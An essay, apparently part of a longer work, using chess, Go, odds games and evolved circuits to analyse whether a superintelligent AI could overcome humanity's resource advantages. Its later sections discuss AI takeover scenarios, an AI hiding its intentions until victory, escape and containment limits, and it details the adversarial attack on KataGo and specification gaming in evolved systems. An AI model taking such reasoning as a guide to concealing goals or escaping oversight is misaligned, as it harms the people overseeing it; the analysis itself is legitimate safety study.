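People can sometimes settle a question about a game without searching through the possible moves. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a simple calculation on the pile sizes shows who will win with correct play. Shannon proved that White could always get at least a draw if chess allowed players to pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image and has no winning move either. The proof covers every strategy Black could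 use, including ones nobody has thought of, but it depends on the right to pass, so it doesn't apply to ordinary chess.

Shannon therefore gave up on perfect play and asked how a machine could play well with limited search. His machine looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, counting a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with adjustments for weak pawns and for how freely the pieces can move. It picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the machine. Scores taken in the middle of an exchange are misleading, because a player who has just captured a queen appears far ahead even if the opponent is about to capture one in return. The machine should therefore follow each exchange to its end before scoring the position.

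Even looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this number and still gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth. Suppose White's first option guarantees a score of +1, and the program then finds a reply to the second option that leaves White at −7. The program can skip all the other replies to the second option, because White already has a better one. A program can also discard moves that look unpromising, as human masters do very heavily. In one experiment that Shannon cites, a master considered only 44 positions when choosing a move. But Shannon warned that a move that leaves a piece open to capture can look bad and be very strong, so a program that discards unpromising moves can miss strong ones.

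According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programs that picked out promising moves were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made programs that examined every move stronger. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. It won because it could examine far more positions than a person can and had a good enough way of scoring them, not because it used any fact about chess that Kasparov lacked. Shannon had noticed that a programmer could in principle work out a chess machine's next move by hand, but would need far too long.

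### How AlphaGo narrowed the search in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a game has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, too many to search in full. Programs also couldn't stop searching after a few moves and judge the position, because nobody had a scoring rule for Go that worked as well as counting pieces does in chess.

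AlphaGo, the program that Silver and his colleagues built at Google DeepMind, learned its judgement from examples. They trained it in three stages.

1. They trained a policy network, a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move, to imitate strong human players. After learning from 30 million positions, it predicted the move that the human had actually played 57% of the time. The best earlier result was 44%.
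2. They had a copy of this network play against its own earlier versions and adjusted it towards moves that won. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. They had the improved copy play itself, took one position from each of 30 million games, and trained a value network to predict who would win from there. Taking many positions from the same game had failed, because the network memorised the results instead of learning what a good position looks like.

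The policy network reduces the number of moves worth considering, and the value network reduces the number of steps the program has to look ahead. AlphaGo combines them in a tree search. It plays out thousands of imaginary continuations, and at each step it follows the move with the highest total of

average result of this move so far + a bonus proportional to *P* ÷ (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the probability from the policy network and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried the move. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the end. It then updates the average result of every move on the path. Finally, it plays the move that it has tried most often.

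The bonus lets AlphaGo find moves that people would not expect, because a low probability only delays a move's examination. At first, a move with a 40% probability gets forty times the bonus of a move with a 1% probability. After 39 tries, its bonus has fallen to that of the still untried 1% move, and if its results are disappointing, the search turns to the unlikely move. The search worked better with the original policy network than with the improved copy, even though the copy was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose a wider range of promising moves, while the improved copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

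AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Experts had thought such a victory was at least a decade away.

### Moves that experts had passed over

AlphaGo played its most famous move in 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn early to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts from AI researchers, quotes David Silver's recollection that Go players suspected the operator of making a mistake. At DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the match to the others paused, then spent some time trying to work out why AlphaGo had chosen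 the move.

Silver says the move turned out to be brilliant and helped win the game. He is not a neutral witness, and a single move in a won game doesn't prove that the usual alternatives were worse. Opening play in the corners is better evidence, because players test the same sequences in many games. Experts had refined these sequences, called *joseki*, over many centuries.

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, started from the rules and random moves and improved only by playing itself, without any human games. It won 100–0 against an earlier version that had beaten a champion. Silver told an interviewer that over 40 days of training it discovered the joseki that humans play, then dropped some of them in favour of variations that nobody had known. So AlphaGo Zero had already found the experts' ideas when it replaced some of them with others that worked better for it.

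Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess in the same way. Machines had been beating the best humans at chess for two decades, but in DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, two chess experts who had analysed thousands of the program's games said its style was unlike that of any traditional chess program. Despite their speed, the older programs had apparently left part of chess unexplored too.

Human players came to understand many of the new Go moves by playing them out. In a forum thread, *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*, Go players discussed an AlphaGo corner sequence that looked crude to a trained eye. One of them had asked a professional, whose study group had decided that the sequence was better for White than the old joseki. The professional said that a threat to cut was an important difference. This is second-hand evidence from a single group, but other sources support it. Silver says that today's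 top players use AlphaGo Zero's sequences, and Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shin and others which found that such moves had improved human play.

Experts saw Move 37 and didn't recognise it as good, which resembles strong cognitive uncontainability, but AlphaGo used no fact that was hidden from them. Everything about Go follows from rules that a beginner can learn in an afternoon. The experts lacked an accurate judgement of where the move would lead, and they could make up for this afterwards because anyone can test a Go move by continuing the game. A tenth-century reader with a drawing of an air conditioner would have had to discover physics, or at least build the machine, to find out whether the design worked.

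Experts also leave out some strategies that they have seen many times. Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet many times the amount in the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, told an interviewer that good players had avoided such bets for years because they associated them with bad players, who make them for no reason. In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between European powers before the First World War, a program called Diplodocus played Germany as a naval power and left its border with France nearly undefended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that the strategy worked extremely well. Most players of France didn't attack when they had the chance, because a German fleet didn't seem to threaten them. Zijlstra thinks copying the strategy might improve his average results, but he hates the idea of throwing away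 a good game. His reluctance means that the strategies people use understate what they know how to do. The German strategy also shows that a plan can succeed because of how particular opponents behave, even if a perfect opponent would defeat it.

### How a losing player beats a superhuman one

The strongest evidence that a program that searches better than humans can still have gaps comes from an attack on KataGo, the best publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat KataGo. The attacking program wins nearly every time, even though human amateurs can beat it and KataGo can beat any human playing in the ordinary way.

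AlphaGo Zero had learned by playing itself. The attacking program instead played against copies of KataGo that were not learning, and it learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, an ordinary Go program predicts the opponent's replies as if the opponent played the way it does. The attacking program used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues let it run that network on any position but gave it no access to the network's inner workings. Because a beginner would lose every game and learn little, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

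The attacking program first learned to exploit the way games end. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the program got KataGo to pass while the computer scoring rules still gave the attacker more points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took about 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attack failed in all of the next 1,000 games.

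When the researchers trained the attacking program again, it found a much more serious weakness. The site *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attacking program forms a group of stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the attacking program then surrounds the ring. KataGo misses many chances to save its stones. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

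KataGo's search is measured in visits, the number of continuations it examines before each move, and about 64 are enough to make it superhuman. With 4,096 visits, it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the attacking program. With ten million, which take over an hour per move even on good home equipment, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The extra search helped, but KataGo still usually lost because its search kept relying on the same mistaken judgement of the ring. The attacking program won by exploiting that mistake, and giving it more than 600 visits didn't help it.

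A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, studied the games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the trap against several more leading programs.

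David Wu, KataGo's main developer, offered an explanation in a comment under the post *Go has been un-solved*. A group of stones survives only while it has empty points next to it. KataGo's network may estimate how many there are by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours. This works in more than 99.9% of positions, but it could count the same points twice when the stones form a ring. Large rings hardly ever occur in KataGo's games against itself, so training on those games would have done little to teach it a better method. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

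AlphaGo Zero had a milder gap of the same kind, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college. It learned ladders late, though these zigzag chases across the board are something human beginners learn in their first lessons. A program can play better than the best humans on average and still be weak at something they find easy.

### How well the defences worked

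Wu's team set a small share of KataGo's practice games, 0.08% at first, to start from positions that contained the trap. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacking program. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the improved KataGo. The program won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's kind gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods. They then trained a new attacker against each finished program. The table gives the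 new attackers' win rates, one of which comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Program under attack | Its visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on trap positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
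| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time, and one new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But none of the programs was safe, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Amateurs find them all about equally easy to handle. KataGo had learned about the rings it saw in training, but not the general idea. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally take one back.

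The only defense that fully worked was the rule against passing early. It blocked every version of the passing trick and hardly affected KataGo's strength. Wang and colleagues could write that rule because Go players already had an exact definition of territory that no opponent can take away. Nobody had a comparably simple rule for the ring, so the developers had to train KataGo on examples, and an attacker can look for a plan that the examples don't cover.

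Ju, Wu and colleagues obtained a better result by mixing the two kinds of network (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024). On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published, the attack's estimated success rate was 24% against the mixed network and 70% against a conventional network they had trained in the same way. However, these games came from an existing attacker. Tseng and colleagues had found that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but hard to defend against a new attacker trained against the new defence.

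### What the weaker player needed

KataGo's failure and the human experts' failure have a similar cause. Masters learned the game from other masters with the same habits, so they rarely saw what happened when someone played differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play limits a program in the same way, because its only opponent has the same strength and the same blind spots. Because a searcher examines the positions that its own play leads to, it can be far stronger than anyone else in those positions and still be weak in others. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, as an opponent and to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses.

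This result supports the argument's second premise, that unexamined options often include workable ones, because KataGo had missed a winning strategy despite being far stronger than any human. The result also counts against the simplest reading of the third premise, that the stronger searcher will find such a strategy first. Wang and colleagues expected weak spots, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go. It was less predictable that a program that loses to amateurs could find one using about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo.

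That program, however, could query a copy of its opponent without limit and lose any number of practice games without consequences. Against two other superhuman programs it had never practised against, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games. Pelrine did much better against unfamiliar programs because he understood why the trap worked and could adapt it. People hoping to exploit a gap in a superintelligence's abilities might have neither a copy to practise on nor a second try. A superintelligence looking for gaps in human defences could face the same difficulty, unless it could build a good enough model of those defences to practise against.

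KataGo also stayed fixed while its opponent learned. After losing a ring of stones, it couldn't play more carefully in the next game. A human beginner can do this after a short explanation, and a superintelligence presumably could too. The attack is good evidence that such an agent could have a serious weakness that neither it nor anyone else has noticed, but poor evidence that people could exploit the same weakness twice.

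## Chess at material odds: skill against resources

In ordinary chess and Go, the two sides start with nearly equal forces, so the better player usually wins. A conflict between people and a superintelligence might start far less evenly, because people would control the armies, factories and power stations. Odds games, a tradition in chess, test how far skill can make up for such a gap. In these games, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen.

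They measure skill with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If a player's rating is *D* points below the opponent's,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D* ÷ 400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player who is 400 points weaker should score about 9%. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a master has a rating of about 2200, and a player must reach 2500 to become a grandmaster.

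### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing at odds against Stockfish 14, a chess engine far stronger than any human. He puts his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which would give him about one chance in 1.3 million in a level game. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten.

He tried to avoid large blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. By the usual count he began with 39 points against 30, which is 30% more. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, or 50% more. Each trade also removed a piece that Stockfish could have used to set a trap.

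He did much worse at smaller handicaps. With Stockfish missing both bishops, he won two games out of four. With a rook missing, he lost about 20 games before drawing one, and he needed another 30 to win. With only a knight missing, he lost every time.

A rook counts for only one point less than two bishops, so the point values don't explain why those games were so much harder. titotal attributes the difficulty to the rook starting the game shut in a corner and becoming useful late. In the opening he was effectively playing Stockfish on level terms, and by the time his extra rook could move freely, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. The rook was therefore worth less than its nominal value, as is any resource that takes a long time to bring into use.

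titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in going into the details, because one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replies that by the same reasoning Stockfish should obviously have beaten him without its queen. He concludes that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for any intelligence to overcome. It follows, he thinks, that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a more intelligent one that doesn't. He also accepts that his games tell us very little about how large the imbalance would have to be in a real conflict.

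The side with more material still needs some skill to use it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and chess programmer, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a club player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away. As a child, titotal often lost to his father despite having an extra queen.

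### Why an ordinary engine plays badly from behind

The experiment measured how well Stockfish plays without a queen, which may be much worse than the best anyone could do. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it picks the one that loses by the least. It doesn't favor moves that a person would find hard to answer.

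Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the engine has two options. A quiet move leaves it nine points behind whatever the opponent does. A trap leaves it ten points behind if the opponent finds the right reply, but makes the game level otherwise, and this opponent finds the right reply only 60% of the time. The engine plays the quiet move because nine points behind is better than ten, even though the trap would have given it a 40% chance of drawing level.

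titotal came close to seeing this himself. After his games at rook odds, he remarked that a grandmaster might do better than the engine in Stockfish's place, because a grandmaster could deliberately choose positions that titotal would find difficult.

### How the Leela bots learned to play from behind

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that volunteers modelled on AlphaZero. Its developers introduced a setting called contempt in *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). The setting uses the difference between the players' ratings to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Later that year the developers put a bot on the chess site Lichess for the public to play, and it played without one of its knights. The bot's settings assumed a human rated 2800 and an engine rated 3300, according to the project's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*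 (2023).

Contempt produced reasonable openings and made the bot avoid forced exchanges, but the underlying neural network had learned from normal games. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces were removed. Play was worst when bishops were missing. The network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence", and it neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence caused.

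The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. Marcogio9 explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) that they started from an existing network and had it learn from games between a handicapped Leela and an engine that imitated strong human players. Kolby McGowan, one of the developers, added in a reply to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the two players never swap colours, so the network learns how to play from behind with one colour and how people play with the other. The search can then look for moves that people tend to answer incorrectly. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, and Kaufman says that starting from scratch would have taken millions.

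Examining more positions still caused a problem, because the search also found better replies for the imagined human and so rejected traps that a real one might have fallen into. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposed a remedy. For Leela's own moves, the search works as usual, spending more effort on moves that turn out well. For the human's moves, it does this for only a small number of tries. It then fixes the proportions in which it has tried each reply and keeps sampling in those proportions, even if a rarely tried reply turns out to refute Leela's plan. Leela can therefore search longer without modelling the human as searching longer too.

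Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table gives the share of games that Leela won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, examining 25 times as many positions made the results worse. This qualifies the argument's third premise, that a better searcher is more likely to find a workable strategy. More search helps only if the search has the right goal, which here was to find a plan that beats this particular opponent. That plan may differ from the one that loses most slowly to a perfect opponent. The program that beat KataGo made a similar change by using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

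One player's results allow a fairly direct comparison of the old approach and the new one. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a forum thread by Restrepo (2025), an experienced player with the username M Ansari said he had beaten Stockfish 14 without its queen 10–0, with only one minute per game for his moves. This was the same Lichess setting that titotal had used. He then played five games against LeelaQueenOdds, the Leela bot built for that handicap, with five minutes for each game, and lost four and drew one. He complained that the bot avoided trades even when a trade would have improved its position, apparently to keep more pieces on the board and give him more chances to make mistakes.

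Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, estimated in the same thread that a player needed a FIDE rating of about 2350 to break even with LeelaQueenOdds in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. By the Elo formula, someone rated 1100 would then score about one point in 1,300 games. The formula is crude for such large rating gaps, and titotal may have taken longer over his moves, but his nine wins out of ten are plainly better evidence about Stockfish than about the value of a queen.

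### Results against strong players

The bots' results depend on the handicap, the opponent and the time allowed. Chess players write time limits as minutes for the whole game plus seconds added after each move, so 3+2 is a blitz game and 90+30 is a tournament game that can last for hours. The limits in the table apply to the humans, because Leela usually moves within seconds.

| What Leela gave up | Time limit | Opponent | Points for Leela – opponent |
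|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3+2 | Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's top players | 12.5–0.5 |
| Knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 90+30 | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 22–9 |
| Two knights | 90+30 | Mostly underrated juniors | 2.5–2.5 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 14–20 |
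| Queen | 3+2 | Andrey Belozerov, grandmaster | 14.5–0.5 |
| Queen | 5+3 | Levy Rozman, International Master | 2–3 |

Kaufman reported the games against Caruana, Belozerov and Rozman in Restrepo's thread, and most of the other figures come from Leela Chess Zero. He called Belozerov's result absurd and said he could not make sense of it. Individual results vary a good deal at these odds. In the same thread, Uri Blass pointed to a player rated 2340 who had won his last nine games against LeelaQueenOdds. Blass suggested that playing the bot is "not exactly chess", so some weaker players may do better at it than some stronger ones.

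Training Leela for odds games made it much stronger at knight odds. VnExpress's *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that Leela lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024 with its general network, and later beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5 with an odds network. Liang was rated 2687. The forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* says that before that match nobody had managed even a level score against the knight-odds bot at any time limit. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost to Leela 14–2 at knight odds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he expected to do much better with an extra rook and was surprised to lose that match too, by 9.5–4.5.

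Slower games favour the humans. Joel Benjamin, aged 60 and rated 2473, beat Leela in January 2025 in what Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes as the first knight-odds match at classical (slow tournament) speed. VnExpress reports that he won the first two games by locking the pawns together, a kind of position that engines have long handled badly. He lost the fifth after overlooking a move, then protected his lead by accepting draws in positions where he was ahead. Kaufman, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), said the score was close enough to make beating grandmasters at this pace a realistic goal for Leela. The developers added Joshi's search the next month.

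The games at 90+30 took place in Jerusalem that November. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that Leela, playing without a rook, had a performance rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters. The groups of opponents were very different, but a gap of nearly 600 points suggests that time to think helped the humans a lot. The humans who won simplified into endgames that Leela couldn't hold, and they had to be extremely precise. Lichess scores a player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and nobody won with a score below 97%, while some players lost with scores above 90%.

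The developers estimate from these games that a player rated about 2400 would score 50% in slow games with an extra rook, and that a player rated about 2600 would do so with an extra knight. The knight estimate is less certain because only two of the Jerusalem games were at knight odds.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. The bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games, so Kaufman added one second per move to the time limit. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong won the prize, and even Xiong had a losing record on his first day. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, and it often closed the position so that its opponent couldn't make progress without giving back material.

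Kaufman (2026) announced the contest in the thread *Queen for Knight challenge*. Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, objected there that such fast games prove nothing because it is too easy to make dumb mistakes in them, and he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that the bot would perform several hundred points worse in slow games. He also said that when the bot gives up a full queen, people usually lose only if they make a fairly obvious blunder. Whittington's objection limits what the blitz results can show, but it doesn't explain the wins in Jerusalem, where masters had hours to think and an extra rook.

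### When the bot has few pieces left

The handicaps that hurt the bot most may be those that leave it few possible moves. A chess novice who had played about 15 ordinary games in his life suggested this in a comment under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post about a related bot that offers many different handicaps. He beat that bot within nine games when it played without its bishops and knights. Leela had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, and after a few trades it had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. He concluded that a superhuman search is much more powerful in a large space of possible moves than in a small one.

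He thought he would probably lose if Leela gave up its queen and a knight instead. The two handicaps are nearly equal in points, but this one leaves Leela with two more pieces. He would need to make more trades to simplify the position, which would give him more time to blunder.

His reasoning amounts to a race between trades and blunders. Suppose he wins if he completes *k* trades before making two blunders, and that each event in the race is a trade with probability *p* and a blunder otherwise. Then

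chance of winning = *p*ᵏ × [1 + *k*(1 − *p*)]

If *p* is 80%, he wins 90% of the time when he needs two trades and 74% when he needs four. If the bot avoids trades so well that *p* falls to 50%, he wins 50% of the time when he needs two trades and 19% when he needs four. In this model, avoiding trades helps the bot most when it has many pieces left, which fits M Ansari's complaint and the novice's experience.

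The evidence for the effect is weaker than the model might suggest. The novice didn't test his prediction about the queen and knight. The developers had also trained the bot much more for some handicaps than for others. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman reports that a new network improved the bot by about 100 points at several handicaps of more than one piece, but the developers didn't use it for the handicap the novice had chosen. Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks, although the developers estimate that the two losses are about equal in value. That fits the idea that the number of pieces matters, but the Leela Chess Zero project warns that the difference may change once a network has trained for two-rook odds.

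The public data have other problems. People who start winning may move on to a harder handicap while people who keep losing stay at the same one, which would make the bot look stronger, according to the forum post. One user who played more than a thousand games distorted the results for a whole rating group. People may also copy the bot's fast pace and play worse than they would against a human.

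Whatever the size of the effect, simplifying works because it leaves the weaker player less to search. The novice couldn't search chess as well as Leela, but near the end he could search everything that mattered, so the position was no longer a rich domain for him. The same reason applies outside these games.

### How far the analogy reaches

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argues that some contests are lost from the start. He imagines a chess opponent a hundred times smarter than any human, but with only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces, and says even a casual player would easily beat it. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, he says, starting 30 seconds late would probably be enough to make a superintelligence lose consistently to great human players. He compares taking over the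 world to starting StarCraft with a single worker on a map that the enemy has already covered with bases. In the probability model's terms, his argument implies that *q*, the chance that a workable strategy exists, is close to zero.

Hoel is clearly right that such positions exist, but the odds games show that people can be bad at recognising them. A position can be lost against perfect play and still be easy to win against human opponents. According to Leela Chess Zero, players thought for decades that a master with an extra rook would obviously beat any engine in a slow game. They judged the position correctly but overestimated the master. Hoel's example of a king and pawns is lost against both perfect play and human opponents, so it doesn't help us decide whether humanity's position is more like that or more like being a rook up in Jerusalem.

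Hoel also claims that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because noise increases, information becomes scarcer, and numbers and position count for more. titotal, who is sceptical of an easy AI victory, thinks that several kinds of real-world complexity would help the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology, betrayal and a much wider range of strategies than chess allows. An AI might also acquire resources by persuading people to hand them over, which a chess player can't do with the opponent's pieces. One of Hoel's readers thinks this is the most likely route, with people giving AI systems more and more decisions to make until they can't manage without them. But titotal also points out that an AI caught early might face all the world's militaries while it still depended on people for electricity, and that intelligence would be little help against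 a missile heading for its servers.

Much therefore depends on when the conflict begins. In chess, both players can see the whole board and the game starts at an agreed time. Several of titotal's readers replied that a capable AI would hide its intentions until it had secured victory, so people might never get to use their advantage while it was large. Whether people noticed the danger in time would itself depend on their skill against the AI's. Leela also has to wait for its human opponent to move, but an AI in a real conflict could keep acting while people deliberate.

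Another difference is that LeelaQueenOdds, like the program that beat KataGo, could lose any number of practice games without consequence, which an AI planning a takeover couldn't do in the real world. People needed practice too. According to the forum post, one strong player said he had played about 70 games before his score against LeelaQueenOdds rose above 50%.

Outside chess, the counterpart to simplifying the position is to impose general barriers, such as limits on an AI's tools and network access. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that blocking an essential step makes a particular route to disaster less likely, but that the alternative routes must also be examined. Examining those routes is harder than in chess, where the rules determine every move that a king and rook can make.

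Simplifying also has a greater downside in the real world. A chess player who is a queen ahead gives up nothing important by trading rooks, while a company that takes tools away from its AI loses some of the work it built the AI to do. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts that if an AI fails at the research its developers have set it, they will instead keep making it smarter and giving it more tools, even as it looks increasingly able to escape.

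## Evolved circuits that used physics their designers left out

Chess and Go players know every rule that affects the result, so when they overlook a move, it isn't for lack of facts. Engineers can lack facts, because they design circuits from a simplified description of the parts that omits some of what the real parts do. In the 1990s, researchers began to let computers search for circuits by building and measuring real ones, one after another. Some of the circuits found this way relied on effects that no engineer had planned to use.

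### How an evolutionary algorithm searches

These searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which works much like animal breeding. To find a circuit, the algorithm goes through these steps.

1. It writes each candidate as a string of bits and starts with random strings.
2. It tests every candidate and gives it a score.
3. It copies the candidates with high scores more often than the others.
4. It varies the copies by flipping a few random bits and by joining part of one string to part of another.
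5. It returns to the second step with the new candidates.

The algorithm needs no theory of electronics, only a score that rises a little when a candidate gets a little better. Choosing that score is harder than it looks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives dozens of examples. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to learn to walk, so he scored them on their average speed. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

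### A tone detector without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), presented at a conference in 1996, describes the best-known evolved circuit, which came from an experiment at the University of Sussex. Adrian Thompson used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. Configuring those cells took 1,800 bits, which allows about 10⁵⁴² configurations.

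The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input against a clock or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. A cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than any cell's delay. Many people thought this was impossible with 100 cells.

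Each generation had 50 circuits. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it two tones in ten half-second bursts, in random order, and measured its output. The score was the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones. The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged, and the others were copies with about three flipped bits each. The 5,000 generations required about 250,000 trials of five seconds each, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

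None of the 50 random starting circuits could do the task. The best one gave 5 volts whatever the input. The circuits had clearly improved by generation 650, and by generation 4,100 the behaviour looked perfect. Thompson wrote that some of the signals along the way "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

To find which cells mattered, Thompson then had a program fix the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and keep it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of those had no path of wires to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

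The circuit worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range the chip had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady for one of the tones.

He also suspected the circuit might fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips are exactly alike. To investigate, he moved the final population to a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

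### Oscillators and an accidental radio

Bird and Layzell described a similar experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Layzell had built a board with programmable switches that let a computer connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but he supplied none. Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so he also rewarded circuits for producing a strong output, even if it was only noise.

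Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have been picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that the receiver needed. Many of these circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a hand came near.

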